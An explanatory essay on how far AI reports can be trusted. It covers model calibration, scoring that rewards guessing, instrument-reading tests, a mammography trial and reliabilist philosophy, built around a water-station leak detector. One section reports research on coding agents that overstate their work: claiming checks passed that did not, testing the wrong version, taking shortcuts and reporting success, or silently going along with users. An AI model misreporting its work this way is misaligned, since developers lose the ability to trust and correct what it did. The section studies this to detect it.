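A language model has no single measure of confidence, but one candidate is the probability it computed while writing. The probability of the sentence "valve 3 is leaking" is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each given the ones before it. Longer sentences therefore get lower probabilities, and researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root for a sentence of T fragments. A harder problem is that the same fact can be worded in many ways. If the model divides its probability between "valve 3 is leaking" and "there is a leak at valve 3", each sentence looks doubtful even if the model gives almost no probability to the valve being sound.

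One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works on nearly any task and needs no access to the model's internals, which companies often withhold, but the stated number is itself generated text and can change with the phrasing of the request. A number given before any reasoning can depend only on the question, while one given at the end can also depend on the reasoning and the proposed answer.

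Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to run it several times on the same input and count how often the answers agree. Eight leak reports in ten runs would count as 80 per cent confidence. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and they can all agree on a wrong answer if they share an error, such as a false pressure reading.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while the confidence it states is poorly calibrated, or the reverse. The operator sees only the text on the screen, so the calibration of the stated confidence matters most to her.

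Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used all three methods on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and varied the evidence in the prompt. On school mathematics problems with no evidence supplied, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 92 per cent and its accuracy was 24 per cent. With a correct worked solution in the prompt, the figures were 99 and 97 per cent.

In one condition, which resembles a Gettier case, Kim and colleagues gave the models incorrect reasoning that happened to end in the correct answer. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was then 98.8 per cent, barely below the 99.8 per cent it gave with sound reasoning. GPT-4o did better here, dropping from 99 to 83 per cent. Across their datasets and methods, Kim and colleagues concluded that the models' confidence did not reflect the unreliability of such evidence.

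### What later training did to calibration

Before chat assistants, the results were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported more hopeful results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

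For questions without listed options, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Answers with a P(True) above one half were right more often than the model's answers overall. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the models would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". A model trained this way only on trivia could still separate, to a useful degree, the arithmetic and programming questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

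These were mostly "base" models, trained only to continue text. Companies then train them further to act as assistants, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards responses that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated, though a single adjustment that made all the probabilities less extreme corrected much of this. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

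The training objectives plausibly explain the difference. In the first stage, a model receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the actual text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the model gives too much total probability to the texts it treats as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty. Training that works properly will find an improvement that simple. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a reward, and unless the reward depends on the probabilities, nothing moves them back towards the true frequencies.

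The damage to token probabilities did not necessarily extend to confidence stated in words. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained with RLHF stated confidences that were more reliable than their token probabilities. A developer who measured only one of these could misjudge the other.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, partly trace hallucinations to the first stage of training. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even when the text has no errors.

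They add that a base model that never erred would have to be uncalibrated. "Calibrated" here means that the probabilities a model gives to whole texts match how often such texts occur in its training data. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would be uncalibrated in this sense. Its confidence in its answers could still match their accuracy perfectly, which is what the operator cares about.

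So hallucination is avoidable in principle. The other part of the argument is that it survives further training because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining always scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score however small p is. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. The tenth gave partial credit at best.

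Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen threshold. The expected score of answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and a little algebra shows that this is above zero exactly when p is above t. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent.

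The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, but a wrong guess at the load limit of a lift could do a great deal, an example given in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The pumping station complicates the paper's scheme because abstaining can also do harm. If valve 3 is leaking and the system answers "I cannot tell whether valve 3 is leaking", the water keeps running, so the company would have to set a penalty for abstaining as well as for error.

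The 2026 *Nature* paper tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The researchers tried this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how they would be scored.

| Model | Share right | Share right with safeguard | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and safeguard |
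|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject the safeguard for all four models, but would adopt it for all of them if each error carried a penalty of 1. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the safeguard helped at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero-penalty case, they changed the procedure to pick the better of the two answers.

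The models abstained more often when the question stated a higher threshold, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions stated that answering was worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence.

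This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution. It is weaker evidence that they are the main reason hallucinations persist, because the experiment compares ways of scoring finished models and does not train any model under different scoring. The authors also concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, such as wanting an answer only if the system is more than 90 per cent confident.

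### Results from 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey. Some developers do report scores that penalise errors. The *Nature* paper credits the "net score", which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

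Outside testers now use a similar score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, tests factual recall across fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Declining to answer carries no penalty, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, at 68 per cent.

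The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4 per cent, and Carbon's is 11 per cent. The rate is easy to misread, because a model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other would have a rate of 100 per cent.

If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, then out of every hundred questions Fable 5.1 got roughly 68 right and 22 wrong, and left about 10 unanswered or half answered. Carbon got about 59 right and only 5 wrong, and left about 36. Which model is better depends on how much an error matters. Fable 5.1 scores higher if errors carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 9 for each error, the same answers would give Carbon about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. Both models might have answered differently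 had they known of the penalty.

Abstention scores show only whether a model's confidence was above or below a threshold. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number in *ConfidenceBench*. In July 2026 they reported Brier scores, where lower is better, for 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been at the scene, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

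A human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the two best models, but answered fewer questions correctly (70.5 per cent, against 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro). If the volunteer had stated 70.5 per cent confidence on every question, the score would have been 0.208. Gemini would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7 per cent every time. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score more than Gemini's. One volunteer is too few to support a claim about people in general.

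On more routine work, newer models come close to calibration. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured the confidence that models stated while labelling texts for research. Across 15 tasks, the median ECE was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models all had medians above 0.157.

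Mathematical research gave a very different result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but by September 2026 it had solved 9. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, both worse than if it had given every conjecture a probability of 50 per cent.

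The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75 per cent, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used its ratings to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate how many would be solved. A forecaster who said "10.3 per cent" every time would have had no calibration error, but those forecasts could not have helped anyone choose where to start. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which used related proofs. The model also chose the problems, so nobody saw how it would have rated conjectures it thought unlikely to be solved.

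The gap between 0.07 for labelling texts and 0.51 for open conjectures shows why a claim about a model's calibration should name the task. A water company that bought a model because of its results at labelling texts would know little about how far to trust a 90 per cent confidence figure on a leak report until it had checked a few hundred such reports against the valves.

### Paying for honest numbers

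Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding a model only for right answers when training it to reason often damages its calibration, because the reward doesn't penalize confident guesses. In their method, the model gives an answer and a confidence after reasoning, and the reward combines a point for a right answer with a Brier penalty for confidence that doesn't match whether the answer was right.

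If a model is rewarded with one point for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence, it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected penalty is then p(1 − p). The expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. A model that gave certainly wrong answers with "0 per cent" confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would earn no reward. Damani and colleagues report that accuracy and calibration improved together.

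### From sensitivity to recognition

Sellars's second hurdle was that whoever makes a report must recognise its authority. Confidence can be evidence that something in the system responds to its own reliability only if it varies with the truth of individual reports. A low calibration error doesn't establish this, since the constant program has a calibration error of zero and would attach "65 per cent" to a report from a stuck sensor as readily as to any other. The better results of 2026 show that confidence varies with truth to some degree, and so does the AUROC in the conjecture study, despite the very poor calibration there.

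A system's stated confidence may not reflect its own reliability. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a model trained to predict whether it can answer a question might only be learning how hard the question is for anybody. They tested this with two models of about equal ability but different training text, and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. A model that had learned only that night-time pictures are hard to interpret would still give sensible confidences, as would a person who knew the same thing but had never seen the model's record.

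Even if a system's stated confidence matches its reliability, Sellars would ask whether the system can use that reliability as a reason. Training with a Brier penalty can make the system state the right number without giving that number any further role. The system might report a leak with 60 per cent confidence and then forecast the town's water supply as if the leak were certain. In Brandom's terms, the number would be a dependable response, like a trained parrot's, and other people would be drawing the inferences.

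The models in the *Nature* study abstained more often when errors were penalized more heavily, so something like confidence affected what they did as well as what they printed. P(IK) rose when Kadavath and colleagues put a relevant source document in the prompt, as a person's confidence should when given a good reason. But GPT-3.5 was almost as confident when the working was worthless as when it was sound.

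A system could score perfectly on calibration and still fail a test of recognition, which would have to interfere with the system's information about itself. An engineer could tell the station's software that the technician had found 40 of its last 100 night-time reports to be false, then check whether its confidence fell tonight and whether it withdrew the forecasts it had based on last night's reports. The engineer could then tell it that the technician had been looking at valve 2, and check whether it restored those forecasts.

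## How reliable are reports that start from sensor data?

An engineer who learns that 40 of the last 100 night-time leak reports were false still has to find out where the errors came from. The sensor on the pipe may be faulty, or the software may have misread a good measurement. A check that catches one fault can easily miss the other.

### From the pipe to the screen

Suppose the company's software uses a classifier to decide whether there is a leak and a language model to put the decision into words. The pressure in the line behind valve 3 is normally 4 bar, but this morning it has fallen to 2.1 bar.

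The water presses on a thin diaphragm inside the sensor. The sensor is a transducer, a device that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. Industrial transducers commonly send a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps. If this one covers the range from 0 to 10 bar, a pressure of 2.1 bar produces 7.36 milliamps. If a wire breaks, the current drops to zero, which no pressure in the range would cause, so the program can recognise the fault. But if limescale jams the diaphragm, the sensor keeps sending a current that a real pressure could have produced.

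A converter then measures the current at regular intervals, and the program turns each measurement into a digital value in bar. A brief drop in pressure can fall between two measurements, and the program may repeat an old value if the network fails. The program can also use the wrong scale. Suppose a technician fits a new transducer that covers 0 to 16 bar and nobody changes the program's settings. A normal pressure of 4 bar now produces 8 milliamps, which the program converts to 2.5 bar. The low reading suggests a leak, although the pipe is sound and both devices are working correctly.

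The classifier can be wrong even when the sensor readings are accurate. A fire crew drawing water nearby also lowers the pressure, and condensation on a cold pipe can look like a leak on camera. The language model can then name the wrong valve, or change "possible leak" to "valve 3 is leaking".

Suppose the pressure value is right 99 per cent of the time, the classifier's decision 97 per cent of the time, and the wording 95 per cent of the time. If these steps fail independently, the chance that all three go right is

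$$0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 0.912$$

or about 91 per cent, which is lower than the figure for any single step. The multiplication doesn't even need independence if the engineer measured each step only on cases where the earlier steps had gone right, which is the conditional reliability that Goldman required of reasoning. If she measured them separately and the failures are connected in some unknown way, the answer still lies between 91 and 95 per cent, because the three error rates add up to 9 per cent and the wording alone fails 5 per cent of the time. A change in the rates themselves would do more damage. A hard frost, for instance, could affect the sensor and the camera on the same night.

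The share of true reports could be a little higher than 91 per cent, since a stuck sensor's report can still be true by luck.

### Why late confidence misses early faults

The classifier might attach a confidence of 95 per cent to its decision. It computes this number from the values it receives, so a sensor jammed at 2.1 bar and a real fall to 2.1 bar produce the same confidence if the other inputs are the same.

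Suppose 95 per cent is the right figure whenever the sensor works. A jammed sensor carries no information about the valve, so the chance of a leak is then just the ordinary rate, say 2 per cent. If the engineer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the sensor has jammed, she should put the chance of a leak at

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.764$$

or about 76 per cent. If she knew that it had jammed, she should put it at 2 per cent, and the screen would still show 95.

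To detect a faulty sensor, the classifier needs other evidence of the fault in its input. Real pressure varies slightly as the pump turns, so a value that stays perfectly steady for an hour is suspicious. A low reading is also suspicious if the floor below is dry. The classifier can use such signs only if it receives them and its designers or its training linked them to faulty sensors.

In two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, software acted as designed on a false reading. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor's reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right one's. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down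 until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading set off the same system on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

MCAS responded as Boeing had specified to the value it received, so testing the software on accurate readings would not have exposed the problem. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This check works well when the sensors fail independently. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, both are wrong at once in only 1 of every 10,000 readings. But the check cannot detect the fault if ice jams both sensors at the same angle.

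### Reading instruments from pictures

At the station the pressure reaches the software as a current, but in an older plant the software may have to read a dial from a camera image. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, the BAAI FlagEval Team (2025) tested 18 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,272 photographs and 1,170 computer-generated pictures of gauges, clocks, rulers and other instruments. Annotators recorded a range of acceptable readings for each photograph. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2 per cent of the photographs correctly. It gave the right unit 96.2 per cent of the time but the right number only 30.7 per cent of the time, and it did better on digital displays (80.2 per cent) than on dials (31.5 per cent). Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered "10:10" for 73 per cent of the clock photographs. Advertisements usually show clocks at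 that time, so the model had probably learned what clocks in pictures tend to show.

Photographs from working plants are also hard for AI models to read. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,922 tasks from real industrial monitoring, with oil stains, reflections and awkward camera angles. The best of 24 general-purpose models got both value and unit right in 25.7 per cent of cases, even though each model was scored on the best of its five runs. When asked for the level in an oil gauge, many models replied with a stray word from the picture, such as "STOP". In some pictures, something hid the needle or the scale, so the right response was to decline, but the models often gave a value anyway.

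Shen and colleagues traced 20.7 per cent of the wrong values to the camera angle alone, 18.3 per cent to partial obstruction and 37.1 per cent to several causes at once. These are shares of the errors, so a condition present in many pictures would rank high even if it seldom caused an error.

Newer and more specialised systems can do much better. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model for robots that read 86 per cent of instruments correctly in the company's own test, and 93 per cent when it could zoom in and run code to work out proportions. Its predecessor read 23 per cent correctly. The announcement does not describe the test pictures, but they were probably easier than the industrial scenes, because Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 67 per cent on them. Still, the rise from 23 to 86 per cent shows how quickly a result about a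 particular model can go out of date. Zooming and measuring improved the score, whereas the FlagEval team had found that letting models reason at greater length in words hardly helped.

AI models have also improved at reading clocks. Alek Safar launched ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 analogue clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that, at launch, the best of 11 models answered 13.3 per cent correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent for five people. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) later reported 50.6 per cent for the best model, compared with 90.1 per cent for people.

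A moving needle adds another difficulty. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used 54 videos of three instruments that a testing machine moved at known speeds, with a digital clock in the picture. To pass, a model's readings needed an average error of no more than 5 per cent, after scaling, and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values. GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash failed in every setting, and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed only in the opening and closing settings of one linear gauge. All four read the digital clock almost perfectly. Some models gave the same value for several frames while the needle kept moving, then jumped to a new one. If this happened at a station, the screen would show steady pressure while the line was emptying.

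### Medical images in a prospective trial

Most instrument-reading tests use pictures whose answers are already known. A prospective trial instead uses the system in practice and tracks what happens to people. The largest body of such evidence here comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, whose final results appeared in January 2026.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which radiologists read each examination twice without AI. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

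The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening round misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 per cent higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that aim, but it did not establish that AI support lowers the rate, because the interval includes values above 1. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was clearly higher with AI (80.5 per cent, against 73.8). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support also raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the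 radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

These results are for radiologists working with AI, so they don't measure how reliable the AI's own scores are. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, came closer to separating the two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI acted as a third reader, with its results hidden from the radiologists. Any examination it scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, but people still made the final decision.

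High specificity does not make an individual warning likely to be true. In MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, radiologists using AI recalled about 22 of every 1,000 women for further tests and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, so roughly 28 per cent of those recalled had cancer. A recall is a request for more tests, and anyone who took it as the report "this woman has cancer" would usually be wrong, because so few of the women screened have the disease.

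### When conditions differ from training

The same arithmetic explains how a system can lose its calibration without getting worse at telling leaks from sound valves. Suppose the station's classifier learned from a collection in which half the examples were leaks. It raises the alarm for 95 per cent of leaks and 5 per cent of sound valves, so 95 per cent of its alarms in that collection are true, and a stated confidence of 95 per cent is correct. The company then installs it where only one check in 100 involves a leak. In 10,000 checks, it raises 95 true alarms for the 100 leaks and 495 false alarms for the 9,900 sound valves, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are true. An engineer who knows the new leak rate can correct the stated confidence, but a single camera frame doesn't show that rate.

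Other changes affect the recognition itself. The FlagEval team trained a model further on computer-generated gauges and found that it improved a lot on new pictures of the same kind, but less on real photographs. A water company that tested its camera software on clean drawings of valves should likewise expect worse results on a dirty floor, and it can't tell how much worse without checking real pictures.

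A system's confidence can also stop matching its accuracy when the task changes, as happened with Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model. Shen and colleagues found that models reading gauges gave many wrong readings with high confidence and some correct ones with low confidence. An operator who ignored every low-confidence reading would lose some correct readings and still keep many wrong ones.

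### Agents' reports of their own work

Some reports start from a record of the system's own actions. For example, a coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs programs to complete a task, then writes a summary for the developer. If it runs tests, their output is its sensor data, like a pressure reading, and the statement "all tests pass" can differ from that output in several ways.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 coding agents' reports from real projects with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 per cent). They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence or if the record contradicted it. The rate per claim is lower because one report can contain many claims. The researchers tested their detection program on 2,356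 claims from these reports, and its accuracy figures imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful.

Outright fabrication was a small part of the problem. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. About 4 per cent misreported whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, and another 6 per cent misreported the result of a check. These shares may not hold for errors that nobody noticed.

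Many of the false claims were based on real work. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the line that gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." That line showed that the checker had run, but not whether it had found errors. Another agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" because a health check had succeeded, but the check had examined the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then assured the user that it would start normally. It hung when the user tried it.

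Controlled tests have given more favourable results. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small repositories that each offered a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most never both took the shortcut and reported success, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. But 12 is a small number of runs, and an agent that cheated in one run out of five would have about a 7 per cent chance of not cheating in any of them. The study also counted a narrower kind of misconduct than Yang and colleagues did, in much shorter tasks, so its results are compatible with theirs.

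The agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never silently went along with the user in six replies, whereas Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did every time.

A false report of this kind need not be deceptive. *DecepEval* (2026), a test for deception in agents, has a judge compare an agent's final report with the full log of its actions. If the agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, a later failure on hidden tests counts as an ordinary error. The judge can call the report deceptive only if the log shows that the agent saw a failure, or skipped a check, and then claimed the opposite. An accurate account of an incomplete test is like an accurate report of a faulty sensor's reading, whereas a claim that a test passed when nobody ran it is not based on any reading.

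An agent's actions usually leave a complete log, unlike the state of a pipe last night, so reports about them are unusually easy to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors to compare each claim with the log. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its warnings were correct. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found only 60 per cent. The researchers caution that their own annotations may share some of the detector's errors.

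### Is a system that learns still an instrument?

Reliabilists have favoured the comparison with a thermometer since Armstrong. Whether the comparison suits a learned system depends on what a measuring instrument is. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrasts a classical instrument, which applies a fixed relation between a signal and a quantity, with a system that learns the relation from examples. With a classical instrument, physics justifies the relation in advance, and people draw conclusions from the result afterwards. In a learned system, the choice of training data and the way designers score errors become part of the measuring procedure, and some of the inference happens before anyone sees a result.

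An engineer at the station can give the formula that converts 7.36 milliamps to 2.1 bar and can test the transducer against a reference pressure. Nobody can write down a comparable formula that leads from 2.1 bar and a camera frame to "valve 3 is leaking". Fu and colleagues think a vision-language model must have the transducer's kind of traceability to count as a valid instrument, and that current models lack it. Traceability here means an unbroken chain of comparisons back to an accepted standard.

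Žliobaitė grants that measurement has long involved inference. A pressure transducer, for example, registers the bending of a diaphragm, and the pressure is inferred from that. She also grants that learned instruments bring no new kind of uncertainty, but she thinks the uncertain assumptions now sit inside the instrument, where the people using it often cannot examine them. Most operators could not explain how a transducer works either, but its manufacturer could.

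A reliabilist can reply that nobody needs the explanation if the technician opens enough valves and finds the reports are true. This would show the system works on cases like those the technician checked, but the reference class problem remains. If a transducer is accurate at 2, 5 and 8 bar, its physics gives a good reason to trust it at 6. A leak detector's success on 400 clear mornings gives a much weaker reason to trust it in fog, because nobody knows which features of the picture it relies on.

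Two systems with the same name may measure differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer version of a mammography program gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. There was almost no difference for interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version may well get a better program, but the MASAI trial tested only the older one.

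An operator should also use a result differently when the instrument has made inferences to produce it. Suppose most leaks at the station happen on Mondays, when the pumps restart, and the classifier has learned to report leaks more readily on that day. If an operator sees a report on a Monday and becomes more confident in it because she knows leaks are common on Mondays, she counts the same evidence twice. She could take the day into account with a plain reading of 2.1 bar, because that reading does not depend on how common leaks are. If the screen shows the pressure and the time of its last change beside the report, she can at least separate what the sensor registered from what the software concluded.

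## Who decides whether a report is reliable enough to count as knowledge?

When the station's leak detector reports a leak, it is less likely to be right where leaks are rare. Anyone who calls it reliable therefore has to say which group of valves, or reference class, she means. A single valve belongs to many reference classes, and the detector can do well in one and badly in another.

### One valve, three success rates

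Suppose tests have shown that the detector reports 95 per cent of leaks and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of its checks on sound valves. If a share b of the checks involve a leaking valve, the share of leak reports that are true is

$$\frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b + 0.02\,(1-b)}$$

The top line gives the true reports, and the bottom line adds the false ones. According to the company's records, b is 10 per cent for old valves, 1 per cent for the network as a whole, and 0.1 per cent for sites that a technician serviced in the past week. In 100,000 checks of each kind, the detector would do as follows:

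| Valves counted | Leaks | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old valves | 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| Whole network | 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Sites serviced last week | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

Valve 3 is old, it belongs to the network, and a technician serviced its site last week. All three percentages are correct, and the detector works the same way in every row. If a reliable process is one whose results are mostly true, the process behind the report "valve 3 is leaking" is reliable on the first description and unreliable on the other two.

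A sensible engineer would ask about old valves at recently serviced sites instead of choosing among the rows. But she couldn't work out the rate for that group from the three figures. Servicing might fix nearly every fault in an old valve, or it might disturb worn seals and start new leaks. If only six valves in the network fit the description, she may not be able to get the rate from the records either. She could also keep narrowing the group, by manufacturer or by the hardness of the water, until it contained only valve 3 on this one morning. The success rate would then be 100 per cent if the report was true and zero if it was false, so calling the report reliable would add nothing to calling it true.

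### Barns and facades

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A man with normal eyesight looks at a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but he doesn't know that the district is full of facades that look exactly like barns from where he would see them. If he had stopped in front of a facade, he would have believed that it was a barn too. Goldman expected readers to deny that the man knows he is looking at a barn. Unlike the operator with the stuck sensor, the man is responding to the thing his belief is about, and the only reason to deny that he knows is the presence of facades nearby.

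*Inferentialism and knowledge* (Zalabardo, 2017) discusses how Robert Brandom extended the story. In Brandom's version, the county has one real barn and 999 facades, so the man is a very unreliable judge of barns there. But the county is one of a hundred in its state, and the other 99 have only real barns. Counties in the rest of the country are like the first one. If every county has 1,000 barn-like structures and there are 50 states of equal size, real barns make up 0.1 per cent of those structures in the county, 99 per cent in the state and about 2 per cent in the country. Brandom adds that real barns may well outnumber facades in the world as a whole, which would make the man reliable again, and asks whether we must also count barns in the galaxy.

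The verdict on the man's belief reverses at each step, although nothing changes in him or in the barn. Brandom concludes that the facts determine how reliable the man is within each region but don't make any of the regions the right one.

### Which process produced the belief?

A similar difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, arises over how to describe the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a case from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, in which Smith looks out of his window one sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple in sunlight. Each type of process has its own success rate, and a reliabilist has to say which one counts. The rate may also change over time. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts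 have improved, so believing the forecast is a more reliable process than it was twenty years ago.

Some reliabilists use psychology to choose the right description. Jack Lyons proposes that the relevant type is the complete procedure by which the mind processed the information, together with any conditions, such as lighting, that affect the processing. This suits software well, because an engineer can look up the program's version and the brightness of the image. It also excludes descriptions based on irrelevant details, such as what the operator was wearing. But the detector processes a reading of 2.1 bar in the same way whether the valve is old or newly serviced, so specifying the procedure doesn't settle whether the success rate is 84, 32 or 4.5 per cent.

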